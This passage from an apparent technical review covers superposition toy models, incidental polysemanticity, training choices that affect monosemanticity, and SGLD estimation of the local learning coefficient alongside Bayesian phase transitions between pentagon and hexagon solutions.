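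In a related kind of network, a few extra hidden units can help training avoid poor local minima. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) trains two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a "teacher" network of the same type, using 1,000 random starts for each of three widths. When a network had as many hidden units as its teacher, the final losses clustered tightly at a few discrete levels, each belonging to a family of poor local minima. Some of these families remained with one extra hidden unit, but with two extra units and a teacher with 17 hidden units, nearly all runs ended close to zero loss. These networks don't need superposition, so the extra units are only analogous to the toy model's second dimension.

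### How features come to share a neuron by chance

Starting weights can also make features overlap even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, but here the features overlap by chance in the starting weights, and training then strengthens the overlap.

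A preliminary report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates the effect in the toy model with three changes. The hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are features (m ≥ n), the model has no biases, and the loss includes an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer. Each input has exactly one active feature, with value 1, so the hidden activations are simply the entries of that feature's column. The penalty therefore adds

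λ Σᵢ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|

to the bracket of the one-feature loss, where Wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because rotating the columns changes this sum, individual neurons now matter. If interference is negligible, each nonzero entry changes according to

d|Wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ

up to constant factors. The growth is proportional to the entry's size, but the penalty takes the same amount from every entry. Entries above the threshold λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and those below it shrink. For example, with λ = 0.056, a column with entries 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 has a threshold of 0.56, so only its largest entry grows. As the small entries disappear, the column's length gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, until one neuron represents the whole feature. The number of nonzero entries falls roughly as 1/(λt)², so this takes a time of order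 1/λ.

The winner is usually the neuron that had the largest weight for the feature at the start. Two features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs collide. What follows depends on the signs of the two weights:

- If the signs are the same, the features interfere. Both weights come under pressure to shrink, and at least one feature soon loses the neuron.
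- If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the output ReLU removes it. Both features keep the neuron and form a digon along its axis.

In the one-dimensional model, opposite starting signs were favourable, but here they leave two features sharing a neuron while other neurons go unused. About half of the collisions involve opposite signs, which predicts roughly n²/(4m) shared neurons for n features and m neurons. The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this formula fairly accurately. It gives 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. The model would need about 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number down to one.

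Sharing causes no errors in this data because the two features are never active together. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on this. If each feature were active independently with a reasonable probability, a digon would produce errors whenever both its features were active. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would then drop sharply, perhaps to zero with long enough training. One of the report's contributors replied that most unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice and that the competition between neurons should still dominate, but conceded that the effect needed testing. The commenter still wanted an experiment that varied the rate of co-occurrence.

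Suppose two features share a neuron as a digon, and one of them acquires a small weight ε on an unused neuron. When both features are active, this can reduce the error, but only in proportion to ε², because the model uses the weight once to write the feature and once to read it. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to ε, so it outweighs that reduction when ε is small. A digon that has settled on one neuron is therefore a local minimum however often its features co-occur, and long training with small steps won't split it. Co-occurrence would have to separate the features earlier, while their columns are still spread over many neurons, and whether it does so probably depends on how weak the penalty is.

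The commenter also asked why the penalty was needed, since opposite features add no loss without it either. The contributor answered that without the penalty, every neuron would have some weight for every feature, and the neurons would no longer be meaningful units. One could then study only the angles between columns.

Shi and colleagues conclude from this work that polysemantic neurons alone aren't enough to tell why features are mixed. To show that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, one has to count the features that can be recovered from it. The remedy also depends on the cause. Adding neurons until they match the number of features removes the need for superposition, but accidental sharing persists until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. *Incidental polysemanticity* instead suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing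 weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and resuming training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

### Learning rate, starting biases and penalties

If several arrangements have the same loss, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) deliberately changed which one it learned. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 dimensions, and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features.

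Models trained at different learning rates reached practically the same loss but had very different internals. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate in these runs, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these solutions lie in separate basins of the loss. If a path of equal loss connected the solutions, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levelled off.

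The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started new models with biases around −1. At that level no neuron fires and no gradient reaches the weights, the same dead state that traps features in the polygon experiments. They therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone during the first half of training, which slowly raised the biases until neurons began to fire and the weights could learn normally. These models became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with comparable loss.

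The exact starting bias didn't matter as long as it was below about −√p, where p is the probability that a feature fires. With p = 1/64 this is −0.125, roughly the size of a neuron's typical input at the start of training. When the starting bias was closer to zero, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped quickly. Starting with a negative bias also worked less well on a harder task, in which the network had to output the absolute values of the features. On that task, the more monosemantic models had lower losses, but training produced them reliably only if the weight decay was slow or the learning rate was high. When the expected number of active features was about twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

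Jermyn and colleagues compared their method with an L1 penalty on the activations. The best model they found with the penalty was about as monosemantic but had a slightly higher loss. They point out that a starting bias changes the path that training takes through an unchanged loss, while a penalty changes the loss itself.

An L1 penalty makes neurons more monosemantic in Jermyn and colleagues' network, but it makes features share neurons in Lecomte and colleagues' toy model. In both cases, the penalty discourages a feature from spreading over many neurons but adds no extra penalty when two features share one. The toy model's hidden layer is linear, so a neuron can carry one feature as a positive activation and another as a negative one. The neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' network have a ReLU, which cuts off negative activations and rules out that kind of sharing.

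Weight decay on W affects how many features the model stores. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* uses the toy model with many features of unequal frequency. Almost all columns of W were longer than 1/2 when weight decay was weak, but only about m/n of them were when it was strong, which is about as many features as there are dimensions. The pattern held for several distributions of feature frequency.

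The growth law suggests why. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay of strength γ adds the term −γWᵢ to it, so a short column can grow only if (4/3)·p·I is larger than γ. Interference slows growth further, so a feature that has to squeeze in among others needs to be more frequent or more important to survive than one with a direction to itself. Strong decay removes the crowded features first. (Adam rescales the gradients, so the exact threshold doesn't carry over to models trained with it.)

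### Identical features that end up in two groups

The models of Guo and colleagues have far more features than those in the polygon experiments, and their outcome seems to depend much less on chance. In narrow models, the identical features split into a stored and an unstored group. The data distribution doesn't determine which group a feature joins, so the random starting directions and the random batches must determine it.

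The number of features in each group, however, hardly depends on chance. When Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten seeds, the variation in the loss and in the fraction of stored features was too small to see in their plots. Training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 made no difference either. A single run of a two-dimensional model can end with three features or five, but these differences largely average out in a model with thousands of features.

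The counts also agree with a theory that doesn't model training. The theory assumes that r features have columns of equal length and the other columns are zero, and it predicts the r with the lowest estimated loss. Storing one more feature removes that feature's error but adds interference to all the features already stored. For 10,000 features with 50 active at a time, the formula for the critical width gives 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265. In the experiments, models with 350 or more dimensions stored all 10,000 features.

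This agreement suggests that training gets close to the best number of stored features, at least with these settings. Guo and colleagues used Adam with large batches of fresh data, 2,000 warm-up steps and a learning rate that then fell to a twentieth of its peak. Their ten seeds changed the starting directions but not the starting lengths, which were always 1, so the experiment doesn't test whether short starting columns would lead to the same split.

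With this start, the unstored features must have lost their columns during training. This is the reverse of training from small weights, where all features start out unstored.

The final biases partly reflect the course of training. The best bias for an unstored feature is 0.005 in these models, but Guo and colleagues found that the biases of unstored features typically settle below zero, where no gradient can bring them back up. This increases the error on an unstored feature by only about 0.4%.

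The starting lengths probably explain the negative biases. For example, with 10,000 random columns of length 1 in 100 dimensions, the interference on each output has a typical size of 0.8, almost as large as the average value of an active feature. Lowering the biases quickly suppresses this interference, and features that then lose their columns are left with negative biases.

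## Measuring degeneracy during training with the local learning coefficient

The lengths, angles and biases that identify a polygon are easy to interpret only because the toy model is tiny and its features are known. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues also tracked an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) during training, which can be computed without knowing the features. The LLC, written λ, measures how degenerate the loss is around a point, meaning how much room the weights have to move without raising the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues adapted Watanabe's coefficient to a single point in weight space and proposed a way to estimate it.

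### Volume near a minimum

Take a local minimum w* and all the nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. Call the volume of this set V(ε). As ε shrinks to zero, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the LLC.

Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights each. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the set of weights with loss at most ε is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so the set is a cross along them. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is 8ε^¼ − 4√ε. The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003, while the cross has an area of 0.76, or 19% of the square.

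A lower λ therefore means more room near the minimum. Halving a small ε halves the area of the disc but reduces that of the cross by only about 16%. In information terms, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved. Making a valley twice as steep changes c but not λ, which distinguishes the LLC from curvature-based measures of flatness.

Researchers often describe λ as a measure of complexity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, uses the phrase "effective local complexity", meaning complexity for a particular model, not for the task. Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has one weight w and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function (w = 1) has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table (w = 0) has λ = 1/16 because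 the output hardly changes when w moves slightly from zero.

### Counting directions at the polygons

In the simplest case, the loss rises quadratically in some directions and stays constant in all the others. Then λ is half the number of directions in which it rises.

In the model with two features and one hidden dimension, changing either weight at the digon raises the loss, so λ = 1. On the arc where failed runs end, only moving off the arc raises the loss, so λ = 1/2. The failed runs therefore end at the more degenerate solution, which is also the worse one.

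A model with six features and two hidden dimensions has 12 entries in W and six biases, or 18 parameters in all. Chen and colleagues showed that the simple count applies to three of its critical points:

- At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged. The other 17 directions raise it, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.
- At the pentagon, the sixth feature has a negative bias and never fires. Its bias and the two entries of its column can all change slightly without any effect. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7.
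- At 5⁺, the pentagon whose left-over feature has a positive bias, that bias has to be exactly 1/12 and the column has to be zero. Only rotation is free, so λ is 8.5 again.

Each additional corner fixes one column and one bias, which adds 3/2 to λ. If all leftover features have negative biases, a 7-gon has λ = 10 and an 8-gon has λ = 11.5. But λ doesn't depend only on the number of features reproduced, since the hexagon has the same λ as 5⁺ even though it reproduces six features and 5⁺ only five.

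### How the estimator works

Nobody can count directions by hand in most networks, so Lau and colleagues' estimator perturbs the weights at random and measures how far the loss rises. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), gradient descent with noise added at every step. With n training examples, the estimator works as follows.

1. Start a copy of the model at the current weights w*.
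2. At each step, change the weights w by (η/2)[−(n/log n)∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)], and add Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight. Here ∇L is the gradient of the training loss, η is the step size and γ is the strength of a tether that pulls the weights back towards w*.
3. Record the loss along the way, ignoring the early steps before it levels off.
4. Subtract the loss at w* from the average recorded loss and multiply the difference by n/log n.

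The noise pushes the weights uphill while the gradient pulls them back down. Suppose the loss rises by kx² when the weights move a distance x from the minimum in some direction, and the tether is weak. After enough steps, x follows a bell curve with variance (log n)/(2kn). The average excess loss is k times this variance, or (log n)/(2n), and multiplying by n/log n gives 1/2. The steepness k cancels, so every quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to the estimate. A flat direction contributes nothing, and one in which the loss rises as x⁴ contributes 1/4.

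The factor n/log n comes from Watanabe's work on Bayesian free energy. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that other multiples are also valid. Researchers often choose one that makes the sampler better behaved.

To measure the local learning coefficient during the toy model's training, Chen and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 sampling steps. They computed each gradient from the whole training set and repeated the measurement every 30 epochs. Over 4,500 epochs, the measurements take about 17 times as many gradient evaluations as the training.

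With n = 1,000, the factor n/log n is about 145, so an estimate of 7 means that the sampler's average loss was 0.048 above the loss at its starting point. λ describes an infinitely small neighbourhood, but the sampler ranges over loss differences larger than the 0.035 gap between the plateaus at 4⁺ and the pentagon.

### The opposing staircases

In all eight training runs with a transition, the estimated λ rose each time the loss fell. Chen and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases". In the 400 runs that started from posterior samples, plateaus with lower loss had higher λ estimates. Chen and colleagues smoothed the individual curves over six measurements, or 180 epochs, so the curves can't show exactly when within a transition the estimate begins to rise.

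This may happen because a dead corner's column and bias can vary somewhat without changing the loss, while a working corner requires particular values for both. Replacing a dead corner with a working one would therefore leave fewer directions in which the weights can vary freely.

To compare the estimates with theory, Chen and colleagues ran the sampler from each of the 18 catalogued critical points. They used 5,000 data points, γ = 0.1 and 10 chains of 10,000 steps each. The table gives the results for six of these points, with the standard deviation across chains.

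| Figure | Loss | Theoretical λ | Estimated λ | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁻⁻⁻⁻ | 0.333 | 0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0000005 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ | 0.153 | – | 4.1 ± 0.7 | 0.000005 |
| 4⁺ | 0.104 | – | 5.8 ± 1.5 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 ± 0.9 | 0.00005 |
| 5⁺ | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 ± 1.3 | 0.00005 |
| 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 ± 0.6 | 0.00005 |

The estimates are too high by 10% for the pentagon, 6% for the hexagon and 17% for 5⁺. They still separate the pentagon from the other two. The hexagon and 5⁺ have equal true values, and although the estimate for 5⁺ is higher, the difference is within the spread. At 4⁻⁻⁻⁻ no feature ever fires, so the loss is completely flat and any sampler that stays nearby will return zero.

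### Escaping samplers and hand-picked step sizes

Some estimates along the training runs were negative, although λ itself cannot be negative. This happened at the most degenerate squares, where the loss is high and lower plateaus are close by. If the sampler moves to one of these plateaus, the average loss can fall below the loss at the starting point, which makes the estimate negative. At n = 1,000, a chain that spends half its time on a plateau 0.049 lower reduces the estimate by about 3.5.

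Smaller steps make escapes less likely. Chen and colleagues couldn't know in advance which critical points a training run would visit, so they kept one step size throughout and accepted the negative values. For the 18 catalogued points, they discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. They chose step sizes by hand for groups of points with similar loss, so that most chains were kept.

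This improves the estimates but makes them harder to compare. The pentagon's step size is 100 times that of 4⁻⁻⁻⁻, but both use the same number of steps. Over a chain, noise alone would move each weight by about 0.7 with the largest step size and 0.07 with the smallest. Lau and colleagues warn that a sampler that takes too few steps, or steps that are too small, may not settle and will then underestimate λ.

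The chains for squares with two or three dead corners used a step size of 0.000001. By the update rule above, the length of a working corner's column would take nearly 8,000 steps to settle even with its bias fixed, and each chain has only 10,000. The estimates for these squares are therefore probably too low. The step sizes increase as the loss falls, so they could produce part of the ordering in the table by themselves. The training runs don't have this problem because they used a single step size, but they have more escapes, which also lower the estimates at high loss.

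### Why the squares have no agreed value

Squares are also difficult because the loss there is not smooth enough for the standard theory. Moving two neighbouring columns closer together raises the loss, but moving them apart doesn't, so the curvature depends on the direction of approach. For a model with four features, Chen and colleagues obtained 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 as candidates for λ. The lowest corresponds to the four lengths and four biases, and the others add one, two or three angles. They leave open the values for squares in models with more features.

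The volume definition doesn't need a smooth loss, and it gives a single value for the plain square. Four angles that add up to 360 degrees can't all widen, so any change of angles brings some pair of columns closer together. Small negative biases can offset a little of the resulting overlap, but they also raise the loss. Every small deviation from the square except rotation raises the loss, and doubling the deviation roughly quadruples the excess loss, whatever its direction. With four features there are 11 independent deviations, so V(ε) scales as ε^5.5.

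When there are six features and the two outside the square have negative biases, the columns for those two features also affect the loss. A short extra column always overlaps positively with at least one corner of the square, and the corners' zero biases can't cancel that overlap. The loss therefore depends on four more directions, which raises λ to 7.5, above the pentagon's 7. The pentagon's negative biases cancel the overlap from a short sixth column, so that column can move without changing the loss.

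Chen and colleagues' estimate for this square was 5.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. If the count is right, the chains all underestimated λ by about the same amount, so their close agreement doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Adding a left-over feature with a positive bias fixes one more parameter and should raise λ by 1/2. The estimates rise by about that much, from 5.3 for the plain square to 5.8 for 4⁺ and 6.2 for 4⁺⁺.

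By the same count, 4⁺ has λ = 8 if it is a local minimum. The true λ would then fall by 1 from 4⁺ to the pentagon, although the estimate rises. At least for that step, the opposing staircase may reflect how the sampler behaves at a finite distance from the critical point. The prediction is easy to test with much longer chains and a larger n, which would keep the sampler closer to the square.

### Away from critical points

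The definition of λ assumes a local minimum, but 4⁺⁺⁻ is a saddle. Weights with lower loss lie right next to it, so the volume V(ε) doesn't shrink to zero with ε and has no exponent to measure. The estimate of 4.1 describes how the loss responds to small perturbations, most of which don't lower it.

Between plateaus the weights aren't at a critical point at all. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated what the usual estimate becomes on a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature. Once the sampler has settled, it is

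−(n/log n)² ‖g‖² / γ

The estimate is negative because the sampler drifts downhill until the tether stops it. With the toy model's settings, a gradient of length 0.01 would eventually give an estimate of −2.1, but after only 500 steps the sampler would still be drifting and the estimate would be about −0.2. So during a transition the estimate depends on the gradient, the tether and the number of steps as well as on degeneracy. Estimates on the plateaus are more meaningful because the gradient there is close to zero.

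Cai uses an alternative based on the variance of the sampled losses, which does not require the loss at w*. Each quadratic direction still contributes 1/2. On a slope, the result has the same magnitude as the formula above gives but is positive, so this method also mixes slope with degeneracy. It is sensitive to noise when the losses come from small batches. In networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. After Cai subtracted the noise, the measure dipped and then rose again in all five runs, whereas the raw variance kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100.

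*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) replaces the loss with the KL divergence, which measures how far the network's output probabilities are from those at the current weights. The divergence is zero at the current weights and can't be negative, so the current weights are always a minimum. The method measures how freely the weights can move without changing the network's behaviour, which differs from λ when the behaviour can change without changing the loss.

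### Better samplers and known answers

The best check on the estimator comes from networks whose λ is known from theory. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates followed the theoretical values closely. However, each theoretical value is the lowest λ among all the best solutions, while the researchers measured λ at randomly chosen ones.

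Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose own λ they could compute. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. It was also sensitive to the step size, and at step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its chains diverged. The best of the five samplers they compared was SGLD with RMSProp, which adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradient. It worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions more reliably. It also failed obviously when its steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a wrong but plausible estimate.

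These results matter for the toy model because Chen and colleagues used plain SGLD and most of their squares are highly degenerate. A sampler that adapts its steps might also remove the need to choose a step size for each group of figures. Nobody has yet explained why such samplers work as well as they do. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual convergence proofs assume the gradient grows at most linearly with the weights. It grows faster in deep linear networks, and also in the toy model, whose loss contains fourth powers of the weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that the estimator probably has a bias that depends on the step size and remains even with unlimited data.

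Researchers now calibrate the sampler more carefully than in the toy-model runs. For small transformers, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports searching over settings, then running eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarding the first 2,500 steps of each. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends making the tether loose enough for the sampler to cover the whole valley but tight enough to keep it out of neighbouring ones. These two requirements can conflict in the toy model because neighbouring plateaus are close in loss.

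Exact calculation avoids sampling but is limited to special cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial loss with two parameters, whereas the six-feature toy model has 18. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives more exact values but leaves comparing them with the SGLD estimator to future work. The pentagon and hexagon could also serve as test cases, since their values are known in a network with a ReLU, which the deep linear benchmark lacks.

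## Bayesian phase transitions and whether they explain the training transitions

The local learning coefficient λ comes from Bayesian statistics, where it helps determine the probability of a whole region of weights. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues used this theory to propose that a matching switch in the Bayesian posterior underlies each jump between polygons during training. The posterior assigns a probability to every setting of the weights given n data points, without involving gradient descent, and it changes as n grows.

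### The free energy of a region

The posterior density at weights w is proportional to e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w), where Lₙ is the average loss on the n data points and φ is the prior, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights was before any data. Chen and colleagues use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every weight and bias.

A region can be probable because its best point fits the data well or because it contains many points that fit fairly well. The free energy of a region combines the two:

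F = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over the region

A lower F means more probability, and a difference of 1 in F is a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose the region surrounds a minimum with loss L. A point whose loss is several times 1/n above L contributes little, because its exponential factor is tiny. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. By the definition of λ, that volume shrinks as n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula,

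F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

where c collects the terms that hardly depend on n, including the effect of the prior.

Going from 100 to 1,000 data points multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by only 1.5. With few data, a region with a low λ can be more probable than one with a lower loss, because more of its parameter settings have a loss close to its minimum. With enough data, the region with the lower loss is always more probable. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection. When two regions swap places in the probability ranking at some critical n, they call it a Bayesian phase transition, even if a third region is more probable than both.

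### The switch from pentagon to hexagon

With six features and two hidden dimensions, the pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. For c, Chen and colleagues use only the prior's contribution, which is half the sum of the squared weights and biases. That is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, which has more and longer columns. The differences are

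ΔL = −0.02055, Δλ = 1.5, Δc = 2.75

and the two free energies are equal when

−0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.75 = 0

The solution is n ≈ 601. Without the prior's contribution it would be about 445. The formula makes the switch fairly abrupt:

| Data points | Hexagon's F minus pentagon's F | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 | 2,000 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 500 | 1.8 | 6 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 700 | −1.8 | 6 to 1 for the hexagon |
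| 1,000 | −7.4 | 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon |

The formula is exact only in the limit of large n, so it might not work for a few hundred points. Chen and colleagues tested it by sampling from the posterior. For each n they generated 10 datasets, and for each dataset they ran six Markov chains, which move through weight space and visit each region in proportion to its probability. Each chain ran for 5,000 steps after a warm-up of 500. Keeping every tenth step gave 3,000 samples per dataset.

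They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the six columns and by the number of positive biases. The pentagon was the most common shape up to about 600 data points, and the hexagon was the most common from about 700. To check the sorting, they grouped similar samples and inspected several from each group. Above 400 data points, the samples were close to known critical points.

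Sorting is unreliable below n = 400 because the posterior is so spread out that many samples lie near the borders between regions or resemble no known figure. Squares with dead corners also start to appear. Very large datasets cause a different problem. At n = 4,000, most chains started near 5⁺, the pentagon whose left-over feature has a positive bias, and rarely left, so the share of hexagons depended mostly on where the chains had started.

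### A missing factor of one half

The close match between 601 and the observed range may be partly luck. Chen and colleagues define the probability of an input x as proportional to exp(−½‖x − x′‖²), where x′ is the model's output. The negative logarithm of this is half the squared error. They drop the half when they define L, so the losses they put into the formula are full squared errors, but their description of the sampling uses the likelihood with the half.

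If the sampler followed that description, the formula should use ΔL = −0.01028 and the same value of λ. The predicted critical size is then about 1,317, twice the observed one.

The samples would still show a real switch from the pentagon to the hexagon, but it would be doubtful how well the formula predicted the switch's position. The accuracy of that prediction also depends on the constant c, and Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms are not well understood. They leave out one standard term, −½ log 2π for each direction in which the loss rises. The hexagon has three more such directions than the pentagon, so this term lowers Δc by 2.76 and cancels the prior's contribution almost exactly. The steepness of the two valleys and how much the pentagon's unused feature can vary also affect c.

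Changing Δc by 1 moves the critical size by about 55 data points, or about 110 with the factor of one half included. With that factor, Δc would have to be −3.0 for the switch to occur at 650 data points. The omitted terms could plausibly account for much of that difference, but nobody has published the full calculation.

According to the table above, about 2 of the 3,000 samples at n = 1,000 should be pentagons. In the run that Chen and colleagues inspected, however, pentagons formed a visible cluster, and every chain visited some less probable region. With the half included and the switch at 650, about 5% of samples would be pentagons, which seems closer to what they observed.

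Uneven data could also blur the switch, because a pentagon has a lower loss when the feature it leaves out happens to be rare in the dataset. Among 600 data points, each feature appears 100 times on average, give or take 9. A deviation of that size changes the pentagon's free energy by about 2.9 and would move the switch by about 160 data points.

### The hypothesis and the observed transitions

The same critical points matter to both Bayesian transitions and transitions in training, but Chen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that when training moves from one region to another, there is often also some sample size at which the posterior switches from the first region to the second.

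Two consequences of the hypothesis can be checked without sampling. If the constants are equal, the critical size satisfies n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL. Training transitions lower the loss, so a solution exists only if λ rises. If a run makes several transitions, their critical sizes should increase in the order the transitions occur, so each transition should lower the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before.

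Chen and colleagues plotted the free energies for every transition they had seen in training and checked whether the curves cross.

| Transition in training | Change in loss | Starting point | Evidence for a Bayesian switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | −0.049 | Saddle | Inconclusive |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | −0.049 | Saddle | Inconclusive |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | −0.049 | Saddle | Curves cross |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | −0.049 | Saddle | Curves cross |
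| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | −0.049 | Saddle | Curves cross |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | −0.049 | Saddle | Curves cross |
| 4⁺ → 5 | −0.035 | Apparently a minimum | Curves cross near n = 380 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | −0.007 | Minimum | Curves cross near n = 1,590 |

In the two inconclusive cases, n is so small that the answer depends on details. For 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻, the prior gives a Δc of about 0.5. The curves then cross near n = 106 if λ rises by 1, near 50 if it rises by one half, and near 10 if it doesn't rise at all. The estimates of λ at these squares aren't accurate enough to tell which of these cases applies, and an asymptotic formula is unreliable at n = 10 anyway.

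A more basic problem is that the critical points in the first six rows are saddles. The free energy formula holds only when the critical point has the lowest loss in its region, which a saddle doesn't. Training can pause at a saddle, but nothing makes the posterior concentrate there as n grows. The λ estimates for these squares therefore aren't learning coefficients in the sense used in the formula.

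The step from 4⁺ to the pentagon matters most, since four of the eight published runs made it. Chen and colleagues estimate its critical sample size at 380 by taking Δλ to be 2, which puts λ at 5 for 4⁺. Their sampler gave a λ of 5.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and values within one standard deviation put the critical size anywhere from about 20 to about 520. If the count of directions that gives λ = 8 for 4⁺ is right, the pentagon has both a lower loss and a lower λ. The posterior would then favour the pentagon at every sample size where the formula applies, and the training transition would have no Bayesian counterpart.

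Sampling the posterior of a related model with five features offers some support. The posterior switched from the square to the pentagon as n grew. The plain square was more probable at small n, and 4⁺ never dominated, as the formula predicted.

The order of successive transitions is hard to check too. In the run from 4⁺⁺⁻ through 4⁺ to the pentagon, the loss falls by about 0.029 per unit of estimated λ at each step. Chen and colleagues also find the two critical sizes close together. The errors in λ are too large to tell which comes first.

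For six features, then, sampling has clearly confirmed only the Bayesian transition from pentagon to hexagon, which training never made. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which says that training transitions have Bayesian counterparts but doesn't require every Bayesian transition to appear in training. However, the evidence that the observed training transitions have Bayesian counterparts rests on calculated curves, most of them with uncertain values of λ.

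### Why training and the posterior can disagree

The posterior gives the relative probability of regions, regardless of the path between them. Gradient descent has to follow such a path, so a run can stay stuck at a pentagon even when the hexagon is far more probable. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may occur in training with a low probability per step. Their chains at n = 4,000 had similar difficulty moving between regions, although they were meant to sample every region in proportion to its probability.

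Bayesian sampling also differs from training in that its noise can move a dead feature's weights at random until the feature becomes active again, which minibatch noise can't do.

Bayesian transitions also differ from training transitions in that they happen as the dataset grows, whereas each training run used the same 1,000 data points throughout. At that size the sampled posterior was mostly hexagons, yet every published run ended at a square or a pentagon. The step from 5 to 5⁺ even moves to a configuration with lower posterior probability. At n = 1,000 the formula still favours the plain pentagon by about 30 to 1, because the small drop in loss doesn't yet outweigh the higher λ.

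*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proposes treating the amount of data processed so far as n, so that n grows during training. Taken literally, this fails in the toy model, because a run with batches of 20 has processed 601 examples after about 30 steps, while its plateaus last for thousands of steps. At most, the order of the Bayesian transitions could carry over to training.

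A theory of how training noise behaves near degenerate minima might help connect the Bayesian account to training. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are harder to reach than others. They conclude that if training settles into a steady state around a minimum, the distribution of weights there is effectively a tempered version of the posterior, adjusted for how accessible the weights are. In the earlier preprint, *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the learning coefficient determines these limits on access. The result applies near a minimum and to long runs, so it can't be used to predict when a run will move from one polygon to another.

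### Later tests and rival explanations

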